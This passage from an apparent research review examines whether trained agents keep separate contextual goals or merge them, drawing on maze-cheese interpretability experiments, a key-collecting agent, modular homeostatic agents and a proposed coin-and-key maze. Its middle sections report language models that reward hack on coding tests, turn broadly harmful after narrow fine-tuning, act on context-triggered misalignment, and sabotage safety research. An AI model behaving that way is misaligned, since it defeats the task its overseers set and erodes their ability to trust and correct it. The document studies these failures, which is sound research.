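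*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) develops a much more general version of this argument. It studies networks whose layers only multiply and add, with gates that switch pathways on or off for each input. In the main example, a network has to transform signals from several input domains and send each one to one of several output domains. Every route requires the same transformation. The network could learn a separate pathway for each route or send them all through one shared layer.

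Both solutions can reach zero training error, but sharing is faster because every route that uses a layer contributes to its updates. In the paper's equations, compared with a pathway that serves one route, a pathway that serves four has a rate factor four times as large in the shared layer and twice as large in the layers on either side. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves little for the others to learn from.

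The number of routes in training affects how strongly shared solutions dominate. With ten input and ten output domains, shared solutions began to dominate reliably when training included about 40 per cent of the routes, and the network could then handle the remaining routes without training on them. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with altered versions of standard image collections, including one set of 10,000 tasks based on handwritten digits.

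The size of the initial weights also mattered. Networks that started with small weights developed shared representations, while those that started with large weights relied on their random initial connections and failed on untrained routes. Both kinds performed well on the routes they had trained on, so two networks with the same training score can differ in whether they have merged anything, for a reason unrelated to the rewards.

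This gives a second reason to expect merging, besides the advantage of simplicity that Ngo described, but only for what the contexts have in common. Training should readily favour a shared navigation pathway, since both pursuits use it. If every training room contains a single object, training could also favour "approach the small object", which fits both colours. But if rooms contain both objects and the right choice depends on colour, no shared preference can earn full reward.

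The theory leaves out two things that matter for these agents. Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, but a network trained by reinforcement has to learn when each value should be active. They also used a supervised loss, which has no penalty for low success. Under reinforcement, a narrow pathway that earns reward early might get ahead before the shared pathway has learned anything useful.

### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning of language models

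Researchers have recently studied a related question in language models, at a much larger scale. A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring rule grades them. Only reinforcement learning has the feedback in which rare behaviour earns little reinforcement.

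In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved harmfully when asked questions unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit a narrow disposition to write insecure code about as well as a broad one to do harm, and the models seemed to acquire the broad one.

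Turner, Soligo and colleagues then looked at why. They obtained the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all by supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's group found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. Zhang's group also searched for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one model on the risky financial advice, again with supervised learning, and varying how the step size rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that fitted the examples as well but was clearly less harmful elsewhere. They note that all their runs may have reached the same solution, so this is only modest evidence that narrower ones are hard to find.

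Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is less general than it looks. They compared 12 combinations of model and training data, again with supervised fine-tuning, on 822 prompts that left room for a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training examples in the model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such trend, with a correlation of −0.07. The −0.73 figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so distance probably predicts single answers less well.

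The internal evidence is similarly mixed. Soligo's group had reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction, which would suggest a single broad disposition. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04 in the same model. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more harmful. Different internal changes can therefore produce similar behaviour, and "general misalignment" may cover several dispositions with overlapping effects.

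*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for dispositions tied to context. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers gave the questions a maritime theme, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7 per cent of those to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

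Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a stronger effect. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. These answers were as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so the disposition was still general, but the context controlled when it was active.

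Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning improves the fit to the training examples in two ways, by shifting the model's overall tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. These correspond closely to s and t₁ in the worked example. Harmless examples push the overall tendency back down, much as blue rooms eventually reduce the general preference for coins, but they do little to change a tendency that is active only around code. The comparison is loose because these models learned by copying answers rather than from rewards, but it suggests that gates sharpen when training includes situations where the general tendency is wrong.

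Retraining can also mislead researchers about how persistent a disposition is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A maze agent's rapid recovery could also have an incidental cause, such as shorter routes to one of the objects.

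### Evidence from reinforcement learning in language models

The main evidence from reinforcement comes from a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025. They trained models on Anthropic's own coding environments, where the models could reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The preparation included supervised training on synthetic documents, but the models learned to hack through reinforcement. The models then misbehaved in other ways, including cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research.

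Later safety training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared from chat-style tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The safety training may have narrowed the situations in which a single harmful disposition is active. Or it may have left that disposition unchanged and added a separate, harmless one that prevails in chats. It isn't possible to tell which happened from behaviour alone. A researcher who could remove whatever the safety training added could test the two explanations, since only the second implies that chats would then become harmful again.

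Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and instructions that included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. The training method scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so once every answer was a successful hack, the advantages were close to zero and the model almost stopped changing, as it would with the perfect baseline in the coin and key example.

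Reinforcing the same narrow misbehaviour can evidently have broad effects in one network and hardly any in another. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed up Anthropic's study by training open models of four sizes on programming contests. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models hacked consistently, but their misalignment varied between models and runs.

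Jose and Stastny's other experiments offer a partial explanation. When they added an instruction during reinforcement saying that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never hacked. So a sentence of context can determine how far the effects of the same reward spread. But the instruction may itself become a trigger for misbehaviour, as instructions of this kind often did in Dubiński and colleagues' supervised experiments. Dubiński and colleagues leave open whether the same happens under full reinforcement learning.

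The researchers then tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement, using supervised training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as acceptable. The model expressed this view when questioned. After reinforcement, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened an association between hacking and misbehaviour that the model had learned in its original training.

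A further test used an association the model did not already have. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect on how often the original model justified moral choices by their consequences. After supervised training on documents that linked hacking with this style of reasoning, the same reinforcement made the reasoning much more common. The results come from one model and one set of problems, but they suggest that reinforcing a behaviour also strengthens whatever the network already associates with it.

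A maze agent usually starts from random weights, without such associations, but it may acquire some during training. If it learns in early rooms to detect coins and keys through the same small-object features, a later reward for coins alone could also strengthen key-seeking.

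## What the maze and key-collecting agents have shown

In the most detailed study of goals inside a network trained by reinforcement, Mini and colleagues examined one of 15 maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralisation. They wanted to know what goals the agent pursued, when it pursued them, and which parts of the network were responsible.

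In the game, a mouse starts in the bottom left of a maze and looks for a piece of cheese. It can move in four directions or stay still. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. At every step, the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. The 15 networks differed in where the cheese could be during training. For the first network it was always in the top-right square, for the second anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Mini and colleagues focused on the fifth, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

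When the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top right instead, and occasionally did neither. In one maze, it headed for the corner even though it was three squares from the cheese.

The agent's tendency to head for the top-right corner is odd, because the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region there during training, so an agent that only went to the corner would often miss it. A commenter on the original write-up by Mini and colleagues took this as evidence that training had built several goals, not all of which maximise reward on their own. But heading for the corner is still useful, since it always brings the mouse close to the cheese in training. The agent might therefore have one routine with two stages instead of two values.

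"Corner" is also an imprecise name for the second target. The researchers first described the agent as combining "get the cheese" with "go to the top right", and treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later called this a mistake, partly because the agent often stops well short of the corner.

### What predicts the choice between cheese and corner

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which it prefers. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the corner. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these.

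They then used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three distances helped predict this: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. On mazes not used for fitting, the predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three distances eliminates about 38 per cent of the errors.

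A much simpler agent, which gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted each by the number of steps to reach it, would also pursue distant cheese less often. But straight-line distances should not affect its choices, because it can't walk through walls. The case for context-dependent goals therefore depends mainly on the two straight-line distances.

There is strong evidence that the distance between the cheese and the corner helps predict the mouse's behaviour. Without it, prediction accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour to fetch cheese near the corner, while in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. This fits the idea that a value has more influence in situations resembling those where the agent used to earn reward.

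The evidence for the other straight-line distance is much weaker. Its correlation with the number of steps is 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The correlation inflates the variance of each estimated weight by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.6, and Mini and colleagues treat anything above 4 as a warning. Dropping this distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and dropping the number of steps lowers it by only 0.5, because the two carry much of the same information. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, this distance stopped being useful in some regressions, and the researchers didn't know why.

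The team had already had trouble with correlated predictors. Their original write-up included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner, and the regression implied that the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was further away. After a commenter warned that correlations can give a weight the wrong sign, the team ran many more regressions on different subsets of the data. The signs of the three main distances stayed largely consistent, but the team concluded that the fourth effect was an artefact. They also had experimental evidence that the number of steps mattered. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances fixed, the agent was far less likely to pursue it.

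Members of the team also sketched a single utility function that might explain the strongest effects. Under this function, the agent gains a little at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't take into account that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would lose little closeness to the corner by fetching cheese near it. The team doubted that this function would match the agent's choices in detail but had not checked. The statistics are therefore good evidence that the choice depends on context, but they can't establish that two separate values produce it.

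### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues next examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. In channel 55, activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and when they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 channels by eye that tracked the cheese this way. Setting all of channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking slightly but reliably across dozens of mazes, and they noticed no other effect.

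A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the agent's choices, and it can carry other information as well. Resampling helps check both possibilities. The researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels convey only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should act as though the cheese had moved there.

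Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect decisions largely through the position of the cheese, but they seem to carry other information too.

Mini and colleagues also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random. Here they measured how much the probabilities of the agent's moves changed, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes:

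| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect of replacing the cheese-tracking channels by 0.38 percentage points and made almost no difference for the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese-tracking channels changed behaviour more than replacing the random ones. If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, replacing them should have had almost no effect when the cheese hadn't moved.

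Turner thought the results somewhat weaker than he would expect from the hypothesis. The team suspected they had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. If so, a better control would use other channels with equally large effects. They also noted that an average over all squares can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones. The 40 and 11 per cent figures avoid that problem because they cover only decision squares, but the random-channel control used the average.

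### Steering the mouse with a single activation

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false position into the channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. The researchers set one activation in the channel to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when there was real cheese elsewhere.

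This worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. One author guessed, without measuring, that editing all 11 channels would succeed about half the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and about 14 per cent of the time for targets in the bottom right. So the agent kept much of its tendency to go to the top right even under this intervention.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight there. They scored each path by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its correct moves, so that long and short paths were comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

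The difference compounds over successive steps. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has about a 1.3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. Both chances are low, although the mouse may still reach the target after a detour.

Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that other parts of the network also contribute to cheese-seeking. This complicates testing for coexistence by ablation. Silencing the 11 channels would probably leave some cheese-seeking intact, so even if corner-seeking survived, the result would not show what happens when the whole cheese value is gone.

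The 11 channels also seem to differ in what they do. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team had some evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently, but did not yet understand how those layers use any of the 11.

### Two vectors that each work in one direction

Steering vectors change many activations at once. To make a "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network on a maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese present and once with it removed. The vector was the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations, and they subtracted it at every step as the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

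Subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to navigate, but it usually headed for the top right instead. In many mazes it behaved as it did with no cheese present, though in some its behavior clearly differed. General disruption doesn't explain the result, because adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

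Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. One author suggested that subtracting it hides the cheese at a particular place, while adding it only strengthens a signal that the network already detects well.

Turner then looked for a similar vector for the corner. He edited a maze to open a path that reached higher into the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those for the edited one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse go all the way into the corner in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting it did almost nothing, and Turner had no explanation.

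The top-right vector often transferred between mazes, but one made in a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. It may therefore encode something closer to a position in the picture than a general preference for corners. At 20 times the normal strength, the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go down or left.

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the two vectors didn't interfere with each other. But both changes favour the corner over the cheese, so the combination is a limited test of independence. A more informative test would reduce corner-seeking while leaving cheese-seeking intact, which neither vector could do.

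### Are the two goals separable?

Coexistence, as defined earlier, requires that a researcher can remove either value and leave the other in place. The maze studies come close to this only for cheese-seeking. Subtracting the cheese vector leaves corner-seeking intact, but no intervention removed corner-seeking, and the team did not trace it to particular channels.

Even the successful half may not show that the mouse has two separate values. Subtracting the cheese vector may mostly hide the cheese from the mouse, much like deleting it from the picture. A mouse with a single routine, "go to the top right and fetch any cheese nearby", would then also carry on to the corner. To distinguish two values from one routine, a researcher would have to change what the mouse does about cheese it can still detect.

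A commenter on the original write-up by Mini and colleagues similarly objected that channel 55 may encode a belief about where the cheese is rather than part of the mouse's motivation to seek it. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a false belief would send the mouse to the wrong place even if its motivation were unchanged.

One author replied that motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean all of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese, when there is any. By this definition, the mouse's motivation does change when someone changes where it "thinks" the cheese is.

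That use of the word is coherent, but it doesn't settle whether values coexist or merge. A single representation of where objects are could serve two values or one broad merged value, so finding it would be little evidence of how many values there are.

Another reply, which is easier to test, is that the different cheese-tracking channels start computations that each make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, channels such as 42 and 55 would each encode the cheese's position and help determine when that position affects the mouse's behavior. The difference between their effects supports this, but the team had only preliminary evidence about what happened downstream of the channels.

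The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in ways that are hard to predict. The author agreed, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured than in this method of control. The objection therefore remains unresolved for the maze network. Resolving it would require an intervention that weakens the network's pursuit of cheese without changing how it represents the cheese's position.

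The two goals look less separate in later layers. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a 2023 student project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to up, down, left or right. These channels indicated the way to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often indicated the way to the top right when it was elsewhere.

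In the discussion of that project, a reader compared this to shard theory. Several components push toward different moves, the network adds up the pushes, and the mouse makes the move with the largest total. The author agreed that the theory fitted well. But if the same direction channels serve both goals, the cross-effect will depend on where in the network a researcher makes the cut.

A smaller follow-up on the same network used a maze with no inner walls to test how far the influence of the cheese extends. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right mainly when it was near an edge or corner, and showed no clear direction in the middle. Cheese changed the mouse's behaviour nearby but had little effect at a distance. The differences cheese made in the network's later layers also shrank greatly once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

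The author also trained linear probes to detect whether the maze contained cheese. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in most layers, wherever the mouse stood. The network therefore carries information about cheese even when that information barely affects the mouse's behavior, as one would expect if a separate gate controlled cheese-seeking. But a probe shows only that the information is available, and a maze without cheese is very unlike those in training. The author presented the results as a starting point for further work.

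### What the other maze networks add

Mini and colleagues studied only one network closely, but they ran some of the same tests on related networks. They repeated the regression on 13 networks, including the original, using about 550 mazes for each. The networks' training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. In all 13, more steps to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner each predicted less cheese-seeking. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. As before, the evidence is good for two of the distances and much weaker for the third.

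Turner also tested the cheese vector on the 14 sister networks. Before seeing the results, he gave an 80 per cent chance that it would clearly work in at least seven of them. It worked in all except the 1 by 1 network, which had no cheese-seeking to remove, and the 2 by 2 network, which sought cheese too rarely for a clear result. Turner judged success by looking at how the mouse's preferred moves changed, so these tests are less precise than the measurements on the main network.

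The sister networks also help show whether agents seek the corner only because the cheese was confined to a narrow region during training. One reader of the team's work predicted that an agent trained with cheese in more varied places would just learn to find the cheese. The team had found mazes in which even the 15 by 15 network went to the top right instead. But in that network's larger training mazes, the cheese still lay towards the top right, so going that way still helped the network reach it. Training with cheese spread evenly over the whole maze would be a better test, and it might produce an agent with a single goal.

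None of these comparisons shows how much retraining the same network with a different seed would change the results. Earlier work had suggested that maze agents prefer objects of a familiar colour to those of a familiar shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's three colour channels, and which channel they used was arbitrary, so a single agent's preference could be an accident of training.

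### An agent that collects keys in order

The maze agent was rewarded for only one kind of object. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town used Heist, a game with several targets. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock of the same colour, and the agent finishes by reaching a gem. The researchers trained the network for about 800 million steps. It had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze agent.

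The agent mastered the game and kept to the trained order even when it did not need to. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

To find out how the network represents its targets, researchers placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations as it walked to an object. At every step they also recorded what the activations would have been with each of the other objects in the same place. The same channels responded to all four objects, with different average levels for each, although the researchers had expected particular channels to respond to particular objects. As the agent walked, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with mean correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer they analysed and 0.931 in the fourth.

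The correlations are weaker evidence of shared coding than they appear. The walls, the agent's position and its route were identical in all four versions, so the activations would probably have changed in similar ways under any coding scheme. Averaging over a whole channel can also hide a small patch of activations that responds to only one kind of object.

The researchers then tested whether activation levels affect the agent's choice by adding the same number to every activation in a layer while the agent was in the cross-shaped maze. In the fourth layer, adding 4.8 made the agent choose the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 per cent of the time, the highest rate for red they achieved in that layer. The agent could still navigate, but at extreme settings it more often collected nothing.

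Even such a crude change can redirect the agent cleanly, but the effects were hard to predict. In the second layer, a positive offset of only 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75 per cent of the time, whereas in the fourth layer the red key required a negative offset. These results don't support a simple scale on which each object has its own activation level throughout the network.

During ordinary play, strongly negative activations marked parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they moved towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. A positive offset may therefore make the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key, which would make green the next target. The researchers couldn't explain why a negative offset led to red.

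If this explanation is right, the offset changes the agent's apparent progress through a sequence and need not strengthen a separate value for green keys. The result would then be less relevant to an agent that has learned to pursue coins and keys for separate rewards.

A more targeted intervention gave clearer evidence about the mechanism. When the researchers set activations to zero in the regions corresponding to three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so the result is less likely to depend on putting the network into an unnatural state.

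But when they shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the silenced regions whatever those regions contained, so the intervention controls where the agent goes. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect. The intervention identifies a pathway that all the targets share, but it can't show whether the network also has separate parts for choosing between them.

Other results suggest some separation in the first layer, where linear probes given a single channel could often identify a particular object. Five channels each identified blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, five did so for red keys, and three for the gem. Later layers combined this information, and a probe given the whole third layer identified the agent's current target 99.3 per cent of the time. An ablation in the first layer might therefore affect one object far more than the others, even if a similar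 ablation in a later layer affected them all.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for separate meanings mixed together in one channel. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a set of activations from a larger collection of units, only a few of which are active at a time. It may assign the mixed meanings to different units. They trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, with four times as many units as channels, but found no units devoted to particular objects. Individual units could still steer the agent towards several objects, depending on how active they were.

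They concluded that the sharing is a real property of the network. That may be right, but the autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, which can happen when the pressure to use few units is weak. If it was weak here, the autoencoders may have just reproduced the coding already present in the channels. Most of the successful steering also required activation values beyond the top 0.1 per cent of those seen in normal play, so it is better evidence of what the network can be made to do than of how it usually chooses.

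The thesis contrasts this shared coding with the dedicated cheese channels in the maze network, and suggests that agents with several objectives may represent them differently from agents with one. But the two networks also differ in depth, game and training, so the number of objectives may not be the cause. The keys in Heist are also steps in a fixed sequence that leads to a single reward. A network has less need to represent its targets separately if it always pursues them in the same order than if each earns its own reward in a different setting.

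The researchers saved 60 checkpoints at equal intervals during training, but most of their results come from one. Comparing checkpoints could have shown whether the sharing was present from the start or replaced an earlier, more separate arrangement. Negative activations still marked regions at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed. A channel that affects pursuit of the blue key at one checkpoint may therefore do something else at the next, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

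## Building the environment and the reward schedule

Neither the maze network nor the key-collecting agent earned different rewards in different settings, so neither could show whether two contextual values continue to coexist. To test this, the environment needs two targets, each rewarded in its own context, and a cue, such as the colour of the room, that indicates the current context. It also needs conflict levels that the experimenter keeps out of training. Finally, the two targets should share some feature, because a network can't easily merge "fetch coins" and "fetch keys" if it detects nothing common to both.

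If agents merge their values when coins and keys are both gold, the shared color may be the reason, or such agents might merge any two values. An otherwise identical environment with silver keys would help tell these explanations apart.

### What existing environments can separate

Most existing environments have some of these features. The cheese mazes of Langosco and colleagues separate an object from a place, and agents still used location as a guide unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

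Another of their mazes separates two features of a single target. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The result concerns how the agent recognises its target and gives little evidence of how many values it has.

Their keys-and-chests game comes closer. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display. Collecting keys had evidently become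 partly independent of the reward for opening chests. But the agent needs keys to open chests and every level contains both, so it might value the two separately or follow one routine that covers them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built similar games on a 15 by 15 grid and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the rewarded goal from its proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When they drew levels at random, agents in the corner maze and in keys and chests kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The threshold depends on the game, so an experimenter has to vary the share rather than rely on a standard figure. Like the earlier games, these have one true goal and one proxy, whereas coexistence concerns two goals that are both rewarded.

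### Competing bodily needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave an agent several rewards at once and used its internal state as the cue. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It has four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, which fall by 0.004 at every step and rise when the agent stands on the matching resource. Each level has a target of 5, and the agent earns reward by bringing its levels closer to their targets. A resource is worth seeking only when the matching level is low, much as a coin is worth seeking only in a red room.

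One study compared two agents with about 1.09 million weights each. One had a single network, trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each trained on the reward for one need, and took the action with the highest total score across the four. The four-network agent needed almost no random exploration to do as well as the best single-network agents.

Halfway through 30,000 steps of training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. Across 50 runs, the four-network agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single-network agent's control of those levels deteriorated and didn't clearly recover.

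This looks like a cross-effect, but the reward formula suggests another explanation. The single agent's reward is the fall in its total drive, which is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four deviations. Suppose one level moves from 1 unit off target to 0.9 while the others are on target. The agent earns

√(1⁴) − √(0.9⁴) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

If the fourth level is stuck 15 units off target, the same improvement earns

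√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.0008

The reward for looking after the other levels shrinks about 250-fold, while the separate networks' rewards stay the same. So at least part of the deterioration could come from how the researchers added up the needs rather than how the network represented them.

The journal article that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew. But in both studies, the experimenters built the separation in. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how each sub-agent learns one need independently and competes with the others only over the choice of action. The results suggest that separate values can be useful, but they can't show whether training would produce them inside one network. To test that, a modular agent is more useful as a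 control whose structure is known.

### A maze for coins and keys

The proposed design sets the coin-and-key game in mazes of 9 by 9 squares without dead ends. Each maze has a red or blue frame one square wide. The agent starts on a random square. Reaching the coin gives a reward of +1 if the frame is red, and reaching the key gives +1 if it is blue. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or after 200 steps. Most training mazes contain only the rewarded object.

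The reward schedule should have no penalty per step. The penalty that Brown and Young used works when a maze has one rewarded object and nothing else ends the episode early. Here, the worthless object also ends the episode, so a penalty could make it the better choice. With a penalty of 0.1 and a discount of 0.95, an agent that reaches the right object on its twelfth step would get a return of about −0.29, while one that steps on the worthless object on its second step would get −0.10. Without the penalty, the right object is always worth more, and discounting still favours short routes.

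The agent sees a stack of 11 by 11 grids of zeros and ones, a format adapted from Abdel Sadek's mazes. Separate grids mark the walls, the agent, a red frame, a blue frame, gold objects, silver objects, round objects and long objects. A coin is gold and round. A key is long, and it is gold in the version with a shared feature and silver in the matched version.

Pictures can make one target harder to see than another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture in the coloured-line maze from 512 to 64 pixels across made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore seem to prefer gems partly because it saw them more often. A coloured floor can also hide targets unevenly. For example, a gold object stands out less in the picture's red channel when the floor is red. A coloured frame avoids this because the squares around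 the objects look the same in every room.

The grid format has its own drawback. If a grid contains only zeros during training, its weights are never updated, so activating it in a test would feed the network arbitrary numbers. The gold star in the earlier predictions therefore becomes a gold object that is neither round nor long, and the green room becomes a room with no coloured frame.

### Keeping the two targets equal

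If the goal stays in one place during training, an agent can learn a route instead of a target. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent solved a grid world whose goal was always in the top right corner and whose lava never moved. Its policy was a small decision tree, so the researchers could read what it had learned. It had essentially learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When positions were randomised during training, the agent learned to solve randomised levels.

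Randomising alone does not guarantee that red and blue rooms are equally hard. The generator should therefore use every layout twice, once as a red room with a coin and once as a blue room with a key on the same square. The agent then cannot infer the room's colour from the walls, distances or positions. Rotating and mirroring the layouts also prevents either object from appearing more often on one side.

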